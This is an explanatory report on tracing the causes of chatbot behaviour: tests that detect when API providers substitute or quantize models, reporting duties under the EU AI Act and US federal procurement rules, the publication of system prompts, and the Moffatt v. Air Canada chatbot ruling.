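|---|---|---|
| Public product | Code in Copilot's web page displayed its fixed election refusals | Whether a classifier or the model triggered them |
| Developer interface, without the product's prompt | A habit that persists there does not depend on the product's prompt | If the habit disappears, whether the prompt, a filter or another snapshot had caused it |
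| Weights | Training gave DeepSeek's R1 much of its censorship | Which training examples, or whose decision, produced it |
| Internal logs and version history | Which account edited a prompt, and when | Whether the edit caused the behavior, unless someone reruns the system |

A developer interface, or API, is not necessarily free of written parts. Moonshot's, for example, apparently had its own filter.

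A tester who has a model's weights controls everything that reaches the model, and the developer cannot change that copy afterward. But the tester cannot learn from the weights what a hosted product adds, such as the filter on DeepSeek's website.

Logs can show that a bad reply came an hour after an edit, but the reply may have another cause, such as a change in the posts that the bot retrieved. Showing that the edit mattered requires a swap test, and a developer that has deleted the snapshot can no longer run one, even if its logs are perfect.

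### Testing which model an interface serves

A swap test relies on the tester knowing which model is running. Companies that resell access to a model, or run published weights for customers, can save money by using a smaller model or by quantizing the weights, which means storing the numbers less precisely. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls it model substitution when a provider covertly runs a different model from the one it advertises and bills for.

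Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a comparison between two batches of text. The tester gives the same prompts to the interface and to a trusted copy of the model. The similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which they contain the same token. The test then estimates a distance:

distance = average similarity within the reference batch + average similarity within the interface's batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches

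Suppose two replies from the same batch match at 10 positions on average, while replies from different batches match at 7. The distance is then 10 + 10 − (2 × 7) = 6. Two batches from the same model should give a distance near zero. The shuffling procedure that Kröger and Barkett used on Grok can show whether chance could explain the distance.

With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, though it was much weaker against the mildest form of quantization. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models and found that the replies from 11 of them differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

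Later tests need much less text. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number, color or city, in four languages. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and they favor different answers. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max chose 42 in all 30 attempts, while Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47. The test compares a model's pattern of answers with the pattern from a trusted source.

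A provider might also divert only some of its requests. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe a method called IRIS that asks for random strings and counts the replies that would be unusual for the advertised model. Suppose the advertised model gives such replies 2% of the time and a known substitute gives them 52% of the time. If an audit finds 17%, the estimated share of diverted requests is

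(17 − 2) ÷ (52 − 2) = 30%

If the substitute is unknown, the method gives only a lower bound.

| Test | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, ten replies per prompt | 77.4% (median) | 5% |
| Bruckner, all 40 combinations of question and language | 92.7% | 7.3% |
| Bruckner, eight combinations, about 120 queries | 89.4% | 10.6% |
| IRIS, with 30% of requests diverted | 85% (mean) | 1.7% |

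These rates are not directly comparable because the tests were designed to detect different changes. The IRIS figures also cover only pairs of models that its questions distinguish well.

Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when substitution is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 services have swapped their model. At Bruckner's best error rate, an auditor would flag about 9 of those 10 and wrongly flag about 72 of the other 990. The auditor would need to repeat the test or find other evidence before accusing anyone.

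The 7.3% is also optimistic for many real audits, because it comes from comparing two halves of the same model's replies. Performance fell when the reference came from a different provider. The result does not cover models that always reason before answering, because Bruckner excluded them.

### What a mismatch means

Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model, and 10 pairs differed by more than the distance that separates the most similar 5% of different-model pairs from the rest. The paper overstates this result when it describes the 10 pairs as differing more than two distinct models typically do. For example, GPT-4 served by OpenAI and GPT-4 served by Microsoft's Azure had a distance of 0.39, while the median for two different models was 0.46.

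IRIS flagged 14 of 15 such pairs. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute the differences to quantization and to the low-level software that performs the calculations. A flag may therefore result from how a company runs the model, even if it is the right model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues more broadly that ordinary operations can change what users receive under a model's name, even when the provider believes it is serving the same model throughout.

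The evidence is stronger when a service's replies match a specific other model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer does not offer access. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers. They audited 24 model offerings from three of the services, and 11 failed an identity check. On a medical exam benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API but about 37% through the resellers. The low score shows that customers did not get the official model's performance, but only the identity check gives evidence of what they got instead. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues caution that even a match with another model does not prove which one was running or that the reseller intended to deceive.

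For closed models, the developer's own API is often the only reference. A tester can compare a reseller's replies with it, but as *From Models to Services* (2026) notes, the developer's API can be compared only with its own past replies. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a version of this comparison that can detect a single step of fine-tuning, using the probabilities that some APIs return with each token. Only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned these probabilities.

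Such sensitivity helps establish when a change happened but, as with Kröger and Barkett's method, not what changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists system prompt edits, fine-tuning and quantization among the changes a deployed model can undergo.

A dishonest provider can also evade a test that it recognizes. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that such a provider could send unusual test queries to the genuine model and ordinary queries to a cheaper model. Bruckner's everyday questions make this evasion harder.

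Cryptography could provide firmer evidence if providers cooperate. The existing system zkLLM can prove that a given model produced an answer, but it handles models of up to 13 billion parameters and can take almost 15 minutes per proof. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a proof for commercial services that would cover the weights, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing words, without revealing the weights. A user could then confirm that a reply came from the configuration the provider had committed to, but the proof would not show who wrote the hidden prompt or whether the provider had authorized it.

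### The EU's distinction between a model and a system

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems. According to its recitals, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Grok's weights are a model, and the bot that answers on X is a system. The recitals also exclude software that only follows rules written by people, so A.L.I.C.E. would probably fall outside the Act, though a version with an added language model would probably be covered.

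Developers of general-purpose models must document them for regulators and for companies that build on them. The most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", carry further duties, including reporting serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act lets the European Commission fine developers from August 2026. The Commission can also request access to a model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. It could therefore run experiments that outside auditors cannot. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned other parts of the Act, especially the timetable for high-risk systems.

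A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, which includes a specification of the model's intended behavior. The specification covers the system prompt, the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. This would help a regulator judge whether a developer had asked for a behavior it later called unintended. But the report goes to the AI Office, not the public, and the code does not require a company that builds on someone else's model to submit its own prompt.

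Under the code, a developer must file an initial report on a serious incident within two days if it caused major disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days if it caused a death and 15 days if it caused serious harm to health. The developer must also investigate the root cause, including the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed, and keep the records for at least five years. Investigators lacked much the same records in the cases of Tay and Tessa. However, offensive posts by a chatbot would count as a serious incident only if they led to one of the listed harms, such as a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights.

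The EU's Digital Services Act fits chatbots less well. Stanusch and colleagues explain that it places extra duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, including a duty to reduce risks to elections. The Act covered Copilot as a feature of Bing. But it defines content moderation as applying to material that users provide, and a chatbot composes its own replies, so it is unclear how far the moderation rules cover a filter that blocks those replies.

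### The US order on "woke AI"

In the United States, federal disclosure rules for system prompts come from government purchasing. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), Executive Order 14319, which President Donald Trump signed in July 2025, directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgments in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

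The word "intentionally" makes attribution matter, because an instruction in a system prompt is fairly direct evidence of intent, while a slant that emerged from training could be accidental. The order lets vendors meet its transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents, and it discourages agencies from demanding the weights.

An official text can easily name a cause that has not been established. One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race of the pope and other historical figures "because it was trained to prioritize DEI requirements". This matches the Gemini episode of 2024, but Google never established publicly whether training, a prompt or some other part of the system produced those images. If training produced them, disclosing the system prompt would not have revealed the problem.

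The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued that December, told agencies how to apply the order. It describes two levels of disclosure:

- Agencies must always request an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or system, user guides and a way to report bad outputs.
- If they decide they need more, they can also ask about system prompts, filters, training choices and evaluations. They can ask a reseller which prompts, filters or fine-tuning it has added to another company's model.

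System prompts are therefore in the optional level, so a federal agency can buy a chatbot without asking for its prompt or learning what the reseller changed. The memo also advises agencies to consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds features, which would have helped NEDA. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) set out a mandatory policy for its contracting officers in May. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

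The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, later adopted different language in its own contracts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the new clause mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build and configure a model that responds factually. The clause takes effect on October 19, 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause does not repeal the president's order or the budget office's memo.

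The GSA clause also requires contractors to report, within seven days, any material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes outputs less truthful. This covers prompt edits as well as new model snapshots, because the duty depends on the change's effect. But the contractor has to notice the effect first, and a prompt edit can be made and reversed before the report is due. The old instructions behind Grok's MechaHitler posts were active for only 16 hours.

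### What developers publish and what users want

Few developers publish the prompts they use. Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 system prompts in July 2025, and only 32 came from official sources:

- Anthropic had published nine in its release notes. They averaged almost 12,000 characters, several pages of text.
- xAI had published four, averaging about 3,200 characters.
- Microsoft had published 17 short templates for companies building on its Azure service. These are suggestions for other developers and do not reveal what Microsoft's own products use.
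- Two came from code used at the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

The rest came from public collections, which include prompts that users extracted from products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI has since published the instructions for Codex, including the rule against goblins.

Anthropic's release notes are the most useful of these for attribution, because they let a reader match a change in Claude's behavior to a change in its instructions. Neither they nor xAI's manually updated repository can prove that the published text was what the model received. Extracted prompts provide a partial check. If many users independently extract the same text and it differs from the published version, the developer needs to explain the difference. Even an accurate copy of the prompt does not show what effect each line had, and Neumann and colleagues found that developers rarely report systematic tests of their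 prompts.

Companies have some reasons for secrecy, such as protecting their methods and making safeguards harder to evade. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people to find out how users weigh these reasons. Of the respondents, 89% wanted at least some transparency about system prompts, although 73% agreed that publishing them posed a security risk. Only 27% wanted the full text, and 23% preferred a summary.

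The survey was small, with a margin of error of about 8 points on the 27% figure. Most participants used AI at least weekly, and only 12% had not known that system prompts existed, so other users might answer differently. Seeing excerpts from real prompts first may also have affected participants' answers.

A summary of the prompt would satisfy many of these users, but an investigator needs the exact wording. In the case of Grok, xAI traced the behavior to three short instructions that a summary might have reduced to "Grok has an irreverent style." In the survey, about 55% wanted information about the prompt when the system was updated, and a dated notice of each change would help investigators too.

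### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued, even if they had already traveled. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied afterward and was refused.

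Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, and that it made "no difference whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot".

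The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was misleading, that the airline made it carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The tribunal found that Moffatt had proved all of this and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

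The tribunal did not need to know how the chatbot worked to make these findings, and the airline had given it no information about that. The decision does not establish that a language model invented the policy, though people often cite the case as an example of this. Moffatt's conversation took place weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and the reply could easily have been a stored line that an employee wrote incorrectly or failed to update.

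The case was simpler because Air Canada provided no evidence about what caused the chatbot's reply. Carelessness is part of the legal test, so a company might defend itself with evidence that it had tested the chatbot thoroughly and that an unforeseeable attack caused the reply. Air Canada offered no such defense, and the customer had shown enough to win, so the tribunal could decide the case without determining the cause. The decision does not bind other courts, and a case involving a different legal test could require more evidence about the cause.

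### When the cause still matters

Compensating a customer leaves open who should ultimately bear the cost. If a vendor had supplied Air Canada's chatbot, the airline might have tried to recover the money from the vendor. The result could have depended on whether the airline had provided the wrong policy or the vendor's software had altered a correct one. NEDA and Cass had this kind of dispute over Tessa, and the terms of their contract mattered as much as the software.

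The right repair also depends on the cause, as it did with Tessa. An Air Canada representative admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. If the reply was a stored line, correcting that line would have been enough. If a model had composed it, the airline would have needed to test any fix by asking the chatbot about bereavement fares in many different ways, and to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model.
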